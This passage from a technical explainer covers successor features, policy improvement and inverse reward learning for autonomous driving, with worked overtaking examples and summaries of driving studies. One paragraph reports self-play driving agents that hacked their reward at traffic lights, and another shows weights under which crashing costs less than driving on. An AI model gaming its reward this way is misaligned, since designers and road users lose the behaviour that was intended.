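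A discount factor of 1 is safe if the policy guarantees that the drive will end, for example by reaching the next junction. If the car can park on the way and never arrive, its total for time spent on the road may be infinite. If the drive ends after a fixed time, the state also has to include the time left, because pulling out with two steps left is worth much less than pulling out with two hundred left.

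Sums over long horizons are harder to learn. With γ = 0.99, each update adds the cumulants observed in one step to 99% of the learner's own estimate for the next step, so an error in that estimate shrinks slowly. Carvalho and colleagues make a similar point about learning which states a policy will reach, because a γ close to 1 requires predicting far into the future.

### One horizon for every cumulant

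Filos and colleagues apply the same discount factor γ to all cumulants. This is awkward for driving because closeness to the car in front matters over a second or two, while a choice of lane can affect progress for minutes. If γ is low enough to suit closeness, the estimate of progress leaves out most of the effect of lane choice. A higher γ adds noise from later traffic to the estimate of closeness.

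Each entry of Ψ has its own Bellman equation, so an engineer can give each its own discount factor. But the weighted total then no longer satisfies a Bellman equation, and plans can become inconsistent. If the calm driver discounts progress and closeness with γ = 0.9 and lane changes with 0.5, overtaking now is still worth 3 and staying for ever is worth 4. Waiting five steps and then overtaking is worth about 6.8, because the lane-change penalty shrinks to 6 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.19. Five steps later the lane change is immediate and carries its full penalty again, so waiting another five steps looks better, and the driver keeps planning to overtake without ever doing it.

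People do procrastinate, so this behaviour might be acceptable in a model of human drivers, but it should not be in a car's controller. With a single γ of 0.9, the delayed manoeuvre is worth 3.4, less than staying, so the calm driver has no reason to plan it. It is usually safer to use one γ, high enough to cover the slowest cumulant that matters, though this makes learning harder.

### A description of a driver in particular traffic

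Ψ depends on the policy as well as on the road. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze. The expected discounted number of visits to one square some distance from the start is 0.16 under a policy that moves at random and 0.66 under the policy that takes the shortest route to the goal. Similarly, the Ψ of a driver who overtakes and stays out is wrong for one who pulls back in after passing the lorry, because it leaves out the second lane change.

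Ψ also depends on what the other drivers do. Suppose the overtaking lane fills up, so that after pulling out the car makes progress of 0.7 per step with a closeness of 0.2. Overtaking now gives Ψ = (6.9, 1, 2.1), which is worth 1.7 to the hurried driver, while staying is worth 4, as before. A model that kept the old Ψ would still give overtaking a value of 8.

Barreto and colleagues count the separation as an advantage because a change in preferences requires relearning only the weights, and a change in surroundings requires relearning only Ψ. This is true, but relearning Ψ is a much larger task. The weights are a handful of numbers, while a change in traffic can alter Ψ in every situation that leads to the affected stretch of road. Since Ψ stores only totals, there is also no record of individual steps to correct.

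As one remedy, *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) treats successor features from earlier environments as noisy measurements of those in the new one. It combines them using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, make the surroundings a second adjustable input. They write the probability of each next state as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. A vector p holds the weights of those patterns, just as w holds the weights of the cumulants. The action value becomes

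Q(s,a) = pᵀτ(s,a)w

where τ is a table with one row per pattern and one column per cumulant. For the hurried driver, the rows for overtaking could be (9.6, 1, 0.3) for a free lane and (6.9, 1, 2.1) for a full one. If each is equally likely, overtaking is worth (8 + 1.7)/2 = 4.85, which narrowly beats staying. The driver would stay if the chance of a free lane fell below about 37%.

That calculation is exact because the first step settles which lane the driver meets. If the lane could also fill up later, the formula would apply the new p to the first transition only and the training conditions to the rest. Nikulski and colleagues bound the resulting loss with a term that grows with the mismatch:

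κ = min(2, L‖p − q‖)

Here q describes the training conditions and L is a constant that depends on the patterns. When the conditions match, κ is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary one for successor features.

On a grid with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, their method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for an established successor-feature method. A version trained only on varied rewards scored 86.8%, and one trained only on varied dynamics scored 91.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from training on varied dynamics. Traffic is harder because somebody has to find a short list of patterns that covers it, and because other drivers respond to the car's actions.

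### What an average leaves out

Suppose Ada always drives with a closeness of 0.1. Ben has a closeness of 0 on most steps, but on one step in ten, at random, he has a near miss with a closeness of 1. With γ = 0.9, both have an expected total closeness of 1. If they are alike in other respects, they have the same Ψ, so every preference vector gives them the same value, although most passengers would rather ride with Ada.

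The defender answers that the list of cumulants is too short. A cumulant equal to 1 when closeness exceeds 0.8 has a total of 0 for Ada and 1 for Ben, so a weight on it separates them. This is the simplest fix, and it works whenever the engineer can say in advance which events matter.

It fails for a third driver, Cleo, who drives perfectly on nine trips out of ten and has a near miss at every step of the tenth. At any step she and Ben have the same chance of a near miss, so every cumulant computed from the closeness at one step has the same average for both. The discounted total of near misses per trip also averages 1 for both, but its standard deviation is about 0.7 for Ben and 3 for Cleo.

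Discounted totals also carry little information about the order of events. Suppose one cumulant records switching on the indicator and another records a lane change. With a discount factor of 0.9, signalling one step before moving gives totals of 1 and 0.9, and signalling one step after moving gives 0.9 and 1. This slight difference can disappear in an average over manoeuvres that begin at different times. A cumulant that records lane changes made without a prior signal would help here too, provided that the state records whether the indicator was already on.

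A traffic simulator would preserve both the order of events and their spread. Carvalho and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a simulator can answer almost any question about the future given enough computing time, while a stored prediction gives immediate answers to a few. That speed is a reason to use stored predictions in a car that has to decide within a tenth of a second.

### Keeping the whole distribution

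Another option is to store the distribution over possible futures instead of their average. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) does this for the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state, which the standard representation averages over all possible futures. In the paper's example, an agent in a T-shaped maze turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. The average spreads the agent's time over all three branches, which no single run does. The distributional version stores three separate patterns with their probabilities.

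Applying a reward function to each pattern gives the return in that future, and these returns form a distribution. The patterns obey a Bellman equation whose two sides have the same distribution, not just the same average. To learn the patterns, Wiltzer and colleagues train a set of neural networks that each generate possible future states. Training compares the whole set of predictions from the current state with a target made up of the current state followed by the set of predictions from the next state.

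One of their tests used a grid in which random wind pushes the agent into the corner of whichever quadrant it occupies. Their networks learned the distinct outcomes, while networks trained independently on the same data all predicted roughly the same blend of them. Another test used a simulated pendulum and four reward functions absent from training. Their predicted distributions of returns were much closer to the true ones than the alternatives' predictions were. A learned simulator did badly because its small errors accumulated over long runs, which weakens the case for using simulation instead.

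The most relevant result for driving concerns risk. On the windy grid, one policy had the higher average return under a new reward, but the other had the higher average over its worst 40% of outcomes. The distributional method identified both differences without further training, whereas a method that stores only averages can rank policies only by average return.

The method requires the state to determine the reward. If pulling out sometimes makes another driver brake, the state has to record whether the driver braked, because averaging the two outcomes into a cumulant of 0.1 would bring back the original problem. Training was also prone to instability, partly because long horizons left little real data in each target. Wiltzer and colleagues found it more stable when they used enough observed steps in each target that the networks' own predictions supplied only about 80% of it. With γ =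 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, that would take about 22 steps, or 2.2 seconds of driving.

According to Wiltzer and colleagues, some earlier methods learned a distribution for each feature separately and ignored how the features vary together. Suppose total progress is 10 or 6 and total closeness is 0 or 2, each with equal probability, and the driver's weights on them are 1 and −2. If low progress comes with high closeness, as in a traffic jam, the drive is worth 10 or 2. If high progress comes with high closeness, as with a tailgater, it is always worth 6. The separate distributions and the averages are the same in both cases, so they don't show this difference.

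*Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) presents the first practical algorithms for learning this joint distribution with a proof that they converge. The distribution covers the whole vector of discounted cumulants, which makes it the closest distributional counterpart of Ψ. Multiplying the vector by any driver's w gives the distribution of that driver's returns. The standard proof for one common method fails with more than one cumulant, so the paper's version of that method allows some of the stored probabilities to be negative, as long as they sum to 1.

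One version represents the distribution by m sample points. Its error bound shrinks as 1/√m, so halving the bound takes four times as many points. The bound grows moderately with the number of cumulants but steeply with the horizon. In one standard case, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a hundred times larger, apart from logarithmic factors. This version also draws m possible next states from every state, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with recorded traffic, where each exact situation occurs once.

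With a distribution, the preference vector turns each possible future into a number, but a person must also decide whether to judge a drive by its average outcome, its worst tenth of outcomes or its chance of a near miss. Two drivers with identical weights could make different choices because one of them minds a bad trip more.

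## Changing driving style by changing the preference vector

A car that has stored Ψ for several ways of driving can choose actions for a new driver by working out the value of each one to that driver and using the best at every step. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) gives the usual names for the two operations. Generalised policy evaluation computes the values, and generalised policy improvement (GPI) picks the action. The procedure is as follows:

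1. Learn and store Ψ for each of several policies.
2. When a new preference vector w arrives, multiply every stored Ψ(s,a) by w. This gives one value for each combination of action and stored policy.
3. Take the action with the highest value, whichever policy it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in the next state.

As a formula, with i numbering the stored policies, the chosen action is

a = argmax_a max_i Ψ^{π_i}(s,a)ᵀw

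Suppose the car behind the lorry has stored two policies. One keeps to whichever lane the car is in, and the other pulls out at the first opportunity and then stays out. With γ = 0.9 and the same invented numbers as before, the car compares four options:

| Action now | Policy afterwards | Ψ | Value to the hurried driver | Value to the calm driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Keep lane | (6, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
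| Pull out | Keep lane | (9.6, 1, 0.3) | 8 | 3 |
| Stay | Overtake | (9.24, 0.9, 0.37) | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Pull out | Overtake | (9.6, 1, 0.3) | 8 | 3 |

The car pulls out for the hurried driver and stays in lane for the calm one. It would do the same if it had stored only the lane-keeping policy. Following that policy from the start keeps the car behind the lorry, which has a value of 4 for the hurried driver. GPI also evaluates taking a different action first and then following the policy, and pulling out before keeping lane has a value of 8.

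*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that GPI works with any set of action values, not only those computed from successor features. Without successor features, however, the car would have to relearn the value of every stored policy for each new driver.

### What the guarantee covers

Barreto and colleagues proved in 2016 that GPI does at least as well as every stored policy, apart from a penalty for estimation error:

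Q^GPI(s,a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in any of the estimated values. If there were no errors, the car could take the best action in the table and then follow the matching policy for good, which would give exactly the value in the table. Instead, it chooses again at every step. Carrying on with the same policy is always one of the options, so choosing again can't make things worse. GPI does strictly better than all the stored policies if different policies are best in different situations, for instance one in queues and another on an open road.

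The penalty can be larger than the difference between two choices. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the guarantee allows a loss of 2, while the calm driver's two choices differ by only 1.

A policy can also be at least as good as everything in storage and still be far from the best possible. Barreto and colleagues bound this gap too:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (Φ_max × distance from w to the nearest trained preference vector + ε)

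Φ_max is the maximum length of the cumulant vector. If the car has trained only for the hurried driver and the calm one gets in, the distance between their preference vectors is 5, Φ_max is about 1.2, and the bound is about 120, although no value in the table exceeds 8. To reduce the bound to 1, the new preferences must be within about 0.04 of the trained ones. The formula is more useful for deciding which policies to store. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a policy only when its preference vector is far enough from those of all stored policies.

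GPI can miss the best policy. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traveller in a new city who has two stored policies, one that goes straight to the best café and one that goes straight to the best restaurant. The café serves no food and the restaurant no coffee. Other places serve both, but finding them takes some research, which carries a small penalty. If the traveller wants both equally, with weights of about 0.71 each, the café and the restaurant are each worth about 0.71, while a place that does both fairly well is worth 1, minus the penalty. GPI never chooses the research, because both stored policies would still go to the same café or restaurant afterwards. Borsa and colleagues conclude that GPI over these two policies is suboptimal for most mixtures of the two preferences.

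A car could face the same problem when it must slow down to line up with a gap before its exit. If none of the stored policies would then move into the gap, slowing down appears only to delay the car.

In practice GPI can still do well. Barreto and colleagues tested it on 250 successive navigation tasks, each with new rewards for collecting or avoiding objects. Their agent's average return was more than double that of an established method for reusing old policies.

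### A motorway test with six hand-written cumulants

Szőke, Aradi and colleagues (2022), in *Skills to Drive*, applied the method to motorway driving. They simulated a straight, three-lane road 1,000 m long in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The other vehicles averaged about 25 m/s (90 km/h) and varied at random in speed and courtesy. Every 50 steps, the simulator gave the ego-agent a new desired speed between 28 and 43 m/s, so it had to overtake to drive at that speed. A drive ended early if the car crashed, left the road or fell below 60 km/h.

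The agent chose one of nine actions every 0.1 s, combining a lateral choice (left, stay or right) with a longitudinal one (slow down, hold speed or speed up). It received 18 numbers describing its own motion and lane, its desired speed and the vehicles around it. Szőke and colleagues wrote six cumulants:

| Cumulant | Value at each step |
|---|---|
| Early end | −1 if the drive ends early, otherwise 0 |
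| Speed | From 0 at the desired speed down to −1 |
| Lane change | 1 for a successful lane change, otherwise 0 |
| Right lane | 1 in the rightmost available lane, otherwise 0 |
| Vehicle ahead | From 0 to −1, more negative for a larger difference in speed |
| Vehicle behind | The same for the vehicle behind |

The last two features are meant to keep a safe following distance and to discourage cutting in. Their formula divides the difference in speed by the car's own speed, so it does not include distance. A large weight on "vehicle ahead" therefore penalises differences in speed and does not indicate a preference for long gaps.

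The agent trained six policies, each with a weight of 1 on one cumulant and 0 on the rest. For example, one policy was rewarded only for avoiding early endings, and another only for holding the desired speed. The lane-changing policy received its reward even if the manoeuvre took the car off the road. The agent trained on 20 million transitions, equivalent to about 23 days of driving, and followed one of the six policies, chosen at random, on each drive.

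Szőke and colleagues compared two versions of the agent. FastRL, adapted from a 2020 algorithm by Barreto and others, uses one network both to predict Ψ and to compute its own training targets. Their new version, DoubleFastRL, adds a second network that slowly follows the first, to keep the targets stable. The first network picks the next action, and the second predicts Ψ for that action. DoubleFastRL's prediction error was lower and varied less during training.

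The main test used the weights (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), in the order of the table above. A third agent trained on exactly this combination with Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values for one fixed reward. The two successor-feature agents had never trained on it. Each agent then drove 100 times:

| Agent | Completed drives | Collisions | Ended for low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
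| Q-learning | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| DoubleFastRL | 88 | 7 | 5 |
| FastRL | 71 | 29 | 0 |

The stored policies completed 88 of 100 drives on an unfamiliar combination of preferences, which shows that they carry over to a large extent. But their safety record was poor, with seven collisions in at most 100 km, or at least one every 14 km, while the agent trained for the task had none.

The weights are part of the problem. The Q-learning agent stayed mostly in the right lane. The other two changed lanes more and took more risks, yet each earned several times as much reward per step. The penalty for an early end is only 1, which the car earns back in two steps (0.2 s) in the right lane. A car stuck in another lane and losing 0.6 per step for missing its desired speed would lose a discounted total of 6 by driving on, so under these weights it loses less by crashing. Knox and colleagues found this kind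 of faulty ordering in most of the published rewards they checked.

The discount factor of 0.9 and steps of 0.1 s also gave the agent an effective horizon of only one second, so it had little incentive to plan an overtaking manoeuvre whose benefits come later.

### How the driving changed

Szőke and colleagues first tested the trained agent on one preference at a time, without retraining it. With weight only on avoiding an early end to the episode, the car drove more slowly, changed lanes relatively little and left longer time gaps in front and behind. With weight only on speed, it drove faster and stayed close to the desired speed. With weight only on lane changes, it changed lanes on nearly every step, or almost ten times per second, which is possible only because the simulator moves the car between lanes instantly.

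They then tried four mixtures, again with 100 drives each. The results below are for DoubleFastRL:

| Preference | Early end | Speed | Lane change | Right lane | Vehicle ahead | Vehicle behind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 early ends, mostly for low speed |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 early ends |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | More collisions and early ends |
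| D | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | Many early ends for low speed |

Changing the preference vector affected lane use most clearly. A negative weight on lane changes kept them to a minimum, while the car changed lanes often under preference B, which had no such penalty. Positive weights on the right lane generally kept the car there for most of the drive. Time gaps to other vehicles were similar across the mixtures, though higher weights lengthened them somewhat. Preference D gave the car no incentive to hold its desired speed, so it often followed a slow vehicle until the simulator ended the drive.

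One overtaking scene showed how the weights interact. With weights of (1, 2, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 1), the car travelled farthest in ten seconds and ended up in the rightmost lane, although that lane had no weight of its own. Szőke and colleagues explain that the car could hold its speed and distances better there, and that the penalty on lane changes was small enough to make the move worthwhile.

Speed was harder to control. Under the mixtures, the car followed its desired speed less accurately than it did with weight on speed alone. Szőke and colleagues attribute this to taking the maximum over policies, because the cautious policy can have the highest value and discourage high speeds. An invented example shows how. The car is below its desired speed, there is traffic some way ahead, and speed and the vehicle ahead both have a weight of 1:

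| Action now | Policy afterwards | Speed total | Vehicle-ahead total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Hold desired speed | −1.0 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Hold speed | Hold desired speed | −1.2 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| Speed up | Cautious | −2.8 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| Hold speed | Cautious | −3.0 | −0.1 | −3.1 |

GPI holds the current speed, for a value of −3.1. If the car sped up now and eased off as it approached the traffic, the totals might be −1.5 and −0.8, for a value of −2.3. But neither stored policy drives that way, because one ignores the traffic and the other ignores the desired speed. Speeding up therefore looks dangerous under the first policy and pointless under the second. As long as the situation stays similar, the car makes the same choice at every step and remains too slow. The guarantee still holds, since −3.1 is higher than the value of either stored policy.

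Storing a few policies that already balance speed against distance should help, but this would take more training, and someone would have to decide which balances to include.

Szőke and colleagues used no human driving data to build this agent. They wrote the cumulants and chose every set of weights, and the algorithm learned only Ψ and the policies. The agent therefore still has a reward function, though an adjustable one. They see this as an advantage for designers, who can try many combinations of weights without retraining the agent each time. That saves a great deal of computing, but it also makes it easier to tune a reward by trial and error, which Knox and colleagues list as a warning sign.

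### One network for every preference

Instead of storing separate policies, a single network can take w as an input. A universal value function approximator, which Schaul and others introduced in 2015, estimates the best achievable value Q(s,a,w) for any preference vector. It learns from a sample of preferences and interpolates between them. Borsa and colleagues note that interpolation relies on the values changing smoothly with w, whereas GPI works even if they do not.

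In the lorry example, as the weight on lane changes goes from −1 to −6, the value of the best plan falls steadily from 8 to 4 and then stays there. But at a weight of −5 the best plan switches abruptly from overtaking to staying, and its Ψ jumps from (9.6, 1, 0.3) to (6, 0, 1). A network that smooths over this jump might predict half a lane change, which neither plan contains.

Borsa and colleagues combined the two approaches in universal successor features approximators. Their network receives a second preference vector, z, which stands for the policy that would be best for a driver with preferences z. The actual driver's w enters only afterwards:

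Q(s,a,w,z) = Ψ(s,a,z)ᵀw

The agent can then apply GPI over any set of z values. If the only z is w itself, it relies entirely on interpolation. If it uses the preferences from training, it does ordinary GPI. It can also use both. The bound on the loss reflects the trade-off between these options. Setting z = w removes the distance between the driver's preferences and the nearest policy, but the network's estimate of Ψ may be poor for a z it never trained on.

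During training, each observed transition includes the cumulants, so it can update the network's estimate of Ψ for many values of z, including those whose policies the agent has never followed. In the café example, a network that trained on "only coffee" and "only food" while sampling other values of z soon made near-optimal choices for mixed preferences.

The larger test used a simulated 3D room with four types of object. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding it for collecting one type, and then faced new combinations, some of which penalised certain objects. GPI over the four training policies did better than setting z = w. Adding w to the training set sometimes worsened the results, especially with negative weights, probably because the network's estimates there were unreliable. When Borsa and colleagues sampled z more widely during training, interpolation improved and almost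 matched GPI. For a car, this suggests storing a few well-trained styles and interpolating only within the range of preferences covered in training.

### Self-play drivers with random reward weights

The largest driving experiments also give the weights to the network but don't use successor features. They use self-play, in which the same learning policy controls every vehicle in the simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulator for this called Gigaflow. Its reward combines reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, and staying centred and aligned in the lane, with penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration and jerk. The simulator draws random weights for each agent, so some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each agent sees only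 its own weights and has to cope with whatever the others do.

A full training run covers more than a trillion transitions and 1.6 billion km, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, a run costs less than $8,000. Szőke and colleagues used about one fifty-thousandth as many transitions, so the difference in results is weak evidence about which method is better.

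Trained without human driving data, the policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including two based on recorded real traffic. In Waymax, one of those two, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, of which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For that test, they set the weights of all vehicles to prioritise safety, reduced the random disturbances and let the policy act more often, so the figure applies to traffic in which every vehicle drives carefully.

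Changing the weights after training immediately changes the driving style. Lowering the weight on red lights, for example, makes the car more likely to run them to reach its goal. The main text shows the range of styles as plotted routes but does not measure how closely behaviour follows each weight. All tests were in simulation, and most did not model cameras or other sensors.

Several projects have since adopted the idea. *TerraTransfer* (2026) draws each agent's weights uniformly from a range for every drive, over terms such as comfort, speed and lane position. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. It confirmed that varying the weights produced the intended variety of driving, but its policies fell short of Gigaflow's results on two benchmarks. This was partly because they collected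 reward at traffic lights in a way the designers did not intend (reward hacking) and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Changing the preference vector after training cannot correct the stop-sign fault, because the reward has no term for stopping there.

Random weights may also make the policy more robust. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested planners trained by self-play with fixed rewards for up to 100 billion agent steps. Scale alone was not enough for them to learn to handle traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied weights as a compelling solution because they expose each agent to many kinds of driver during training.

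This flexibility can reduce performance. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), an ordinary self-play policy had a goal score of 99.29%, while a version that received three reward weights as extra inputs, in the style of Gigaflow, scored 94.70%. Depending on the weights used in the test, part of that gap could be intended, because an agent whose weights place less emphasis on its goal should reach it less often. The paper's own method also gives the policy an extra input and scored 99.41%, so adding an input does not necessarily reduce performance. However, that input assigns the agent a role based on uncertainty during training, and a passenger could not use it to request fewer lane changes.

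A conditioned policy turns w directly into actions, so it has no Ψ for an engineer to inspect. With stored successor features, an engineer can see the expected number of lane changes and amount of progress for each option, and which weight made the difference in the decision. With a conditioned policy, the engineer has to run the simulator to find out. However, a conditioned policy can learn compromises between preferences during training, such as speeding up and then easing off, which GPI misses if no stored policy contains them. In both approaches, people still write the reward terms and choose either the training weights or the ranges from which the simulator draws them.

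## Inferring cumulants and preferences from observed drivers

Inverse temporal difference learning (ITD), which Filos and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses recordings of other drivers to infer the reward terms they share, called cumulants Φ, and a preference vector wᵏ that weights those terms for each driver k. It also learns successor features Ψᵏ for each driver. A person still sets the discount factor, the number of cumulants and the list of possible actions.

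### The recordings and the driver model

The input is a set of demonstrations, each labelled with the driver who produced it. Filos and colleagues used highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator in which scripted policies drive the other cars. In their motorway tests, the state consists of the positions and velocities of the ego-car and the five nearest vehicles. There are nine possible actions, which they obtained by clustering the continuous controls of the Intelligent Driver Model.

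The algorithm assumes that driver k follows a Boltzmann policy:

πᵏ(a|s) = exp(Ψᵏ(s,a)ᵀwᵏ) / Σ_b exp(Ψᵏ(s,b)ᵀwᵏ)

The denominator sums over all available actions b. Each driver needs a separate Ψᵏ, so the model grows in proportion to the number of drivers, which Filos and colleagues list as a limitation. A car that passes thousands of others would have to train a Ψᵏ for each one on a few seconds of driving.

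### Step one: fitting the drivers' choices

The first step is behavioural cloning. It adjusts Ψᵏ and wᵏ to give the recorded actions a high probability, by minimising

L_BC = −(average of log πᵏ(a|s) over driver k's recorded steps) + 0.05 × (sum of the absolute weights in wᵏ)

Ordinary cloning could learn the probabilities in any form. Here they have to come from the product of Ψᵏ and wᵏ.

For the hurried driver behind the lorry, overtaking is worth 8 and staying is worth 4, so the model gives overtaking a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. For the calm driver, the values are 3 and 4, and the probability is 1/(1 + e¹) = 0.27. The hurried driver's step adds 0.02 to the loss if they overtake and 4.02 if they stay.

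The calculation also runs backwards, from frequencies to weights. If a driver overtakes with probability p, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = (Ψ(overtake) − Ψ(stay))ᵀw = 3.6w₁ + w₂ − 0.7w₃

The left side is 4 for the hurried driver and −1 for the calm one. If an observer already knew Ψ and the weights on progress (1) and closeness (−2), the weight on lane changes would be the left side minus 5, which gives −1 and −6 as it should. If all three weights are unknown, one frequency is not enough. The calm driver's 27% also fits w = (0, −1, 0), a driver who mildly dislikes changing lanes and cares about nothing else. Other scenes supply the missing equations:

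| Choice | Difference in Ψ | Hurried driver | Calm driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake the lorry, free lane | (3.6, 1, −0.7) | 98% | 27% |
| Overtake the lorry, full lane | (0.9, 1, 1.1) | 9% | 0.07% |
| Close up on the car ahead | (0.5, 0, 0.4) | 43% | 43% |

If Ψ is known, these three frequencies determine a driver's three weights exactly. Inference is harder with ITD because it must also learn Ψ from the same choices.

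Frequencies close to 0 or 1 carry little information. Over 100 encounters with a lorry, the standard error of log(p/(1 − p)) is about 0.23 for the calm driver and 0.75 for the hurried one. If a driver never stays behind, there is no finite estimate, because a larger difference in value always fits better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a related method whose error bound has the same weakness. One term in the bound grows as 1/√p_min, where p_min is a lower limit on the probability of any action.

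The penalty on wᵏ limits such weights but does not determine their scale, because halving every weight and doubling Φ and Ψ halves the penalty without changing any choices.

Applying the formula to two whole manoeuvres is a simplification. ITD applies it at every time step, so a driver who stays in lane now can pull out a moment later. A driver with a 27% chance of pulling out at every step would have left the lane within ten steps about 96% of the time, which does not fit a calm driver. The Ψ for staying would also have to include the chance of pulling out later, whereas (6, 0, 1) assumes that the car stays behind the lorry for good.

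### Step two: working back to the cumulants

After cloning alone, Ψᵏ is only a set of numbers that produces the right choices. The second step turns it into a discounted sum of something. For each pair of consecutive steps in a recording, it tries to satisfy

Ψᵏ(s,a) = Φ(s,a) + γΨᵏ(s′,a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. The loss is the average size of the mismatch:

L_ITD = E‖Ψᵏ(s,a) − Φ(s,a) − γΨᵏ(s′,a′)‖

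The algorithm holds the last term fixed while it adjusts Φ and the first Ψᵏ. If step one found (9.6, 1, 0.3) for pulling out and (10, 0, 0) for driving on in the free lane, then Φ for pulling out is (9.6, 1, 0.3) − 0.9 × (10, 0, 0) = (0.6, 1, 0.3). These are the cumulants that the lorry example started from.

Ordinary temporal difference learning starts with known cumulants, adds them up into Ψ, and multiplies by w to choose actions. ITD is called "inverse" because it reverses this order. It starts with the actions, finds a Ψ and a w that explain them, and then obtains the cumulants.

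In practice the algorithm alternates between the two steps:

1. Sample some recorded drives.
2. Adjust Ψᵏ and wᵏ to reduce the cloning loss.
3. Adjust Φ to reduce the consistency loss L_ITD.
4. Adjust Ψᵏ to reduce the same loss.
5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Driver k's inferred reward is then Φ(s,a)ᵀwᵏ. The whole procedure runs on stored recordings, without a simulator or any driving by the ego-agent.

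With only one driver, there are no differences in preference to represent, so w can be the single number 1. Ψ is then the action value Q, and Φ is the reward. Step one fits action values so that their softmax (the Boltzmann formula above) matches the driver's choices, and step two subtracts the discounted value of the next step from each to get the reward. The calm driver's values are 3 for pulling out and 10 for driving on in the free lane, so the reward for pulling out is 3 − 0.9 × 10 = −6.

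### Recovery up to scale and shaping

Filos and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that the inferred reward equals the driver's true reward up to scale and potential-based shaping. The single-driver proof is short. Let Q be the driver's true action values and ν the temperature, which is higher for a driver who chooses more randomly:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/ν)

Cloning finds values Q̂ that give the same probabilities. Adding the same number to every action in a state changes none of them (values of 104 and 103 give the same 27% as 4 and 3), so the data allow any function F of the state:

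Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a)/ν + F(s)

Step two subtracts the discounted value of the next step:

r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − γQ̂(s′,a′)
= [Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)]/ν + F(s) − γF(s′)
= r(s,a)/ν + F(s) − γF(s′)

The terms in F have the form of potential-based shaping, so the same policy is optimal under r̂ and r.

Individual rewards can still be far off. The table shows the calm driver's rewards with ν = 1 and two possible functions F. Both functions equal 1 behind the lorry but have different values in the free lane.

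| Step | True reward | Inferred, F = −2 in free lane | Inferred, F = −7 in free lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pull out | −6 | −3.2 | 1.3 |
| Drive on in the free lane | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the last column, a driver who strongly dislikes changing lanes earns a positive reward for doing so. The driver makes the same choices in every column because staying is always worth 1 more than pulling out. An engineer who reads the one-step rewards as the driver's likes and dislikes could therefore get the sign of a preference wrong.

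Even unlimited demonstrations would leave the reward partly unknown, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). A Boltzmann policy reveals neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. If pulling out makes a van brake one time in ten, a penalty of 10 on those occasions and a penalty of 1 every time lead to the same driving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards give the same Boltzmann policy if and only if they differ in these two ways, for any traffic, discount factor and temperature. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous states for a related driver model, in which the reward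 is also undetermined for anything that has zero probability under the driver's policy.

Filos and colleagues list a discount factor of 1.0 for their motorway tests, although their definition of Ψ requires one below 1. Without discounting, the shaping terms add up to F at the start of a drive minus F at its end. These terms leave the best policy unchanged only if F has the same value wherever a drive can end. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the potential to zero in every terminal state.

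The scale of the weights is a separate ambiguity, because recordings can only determine r/ν, the reward divided by the temperature. A driver with weights (1, −6, −2) and a temperature of 2 looks the same as one with weights (0.5, −3, −1) and a temperature of 1. The inferred length of w, which Filos and colleagues read as how greedily a driver pursues a goal, therefore depends on both how strong the driver's preferences are and how consistently the driver acts on them. Scale doesn't affect an agent that always takes the best action, but it does affect one that samples its actions, because, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, multiplying the reward by a number above 1 tends to make the policy less random.

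### Choosing one reward by assumption

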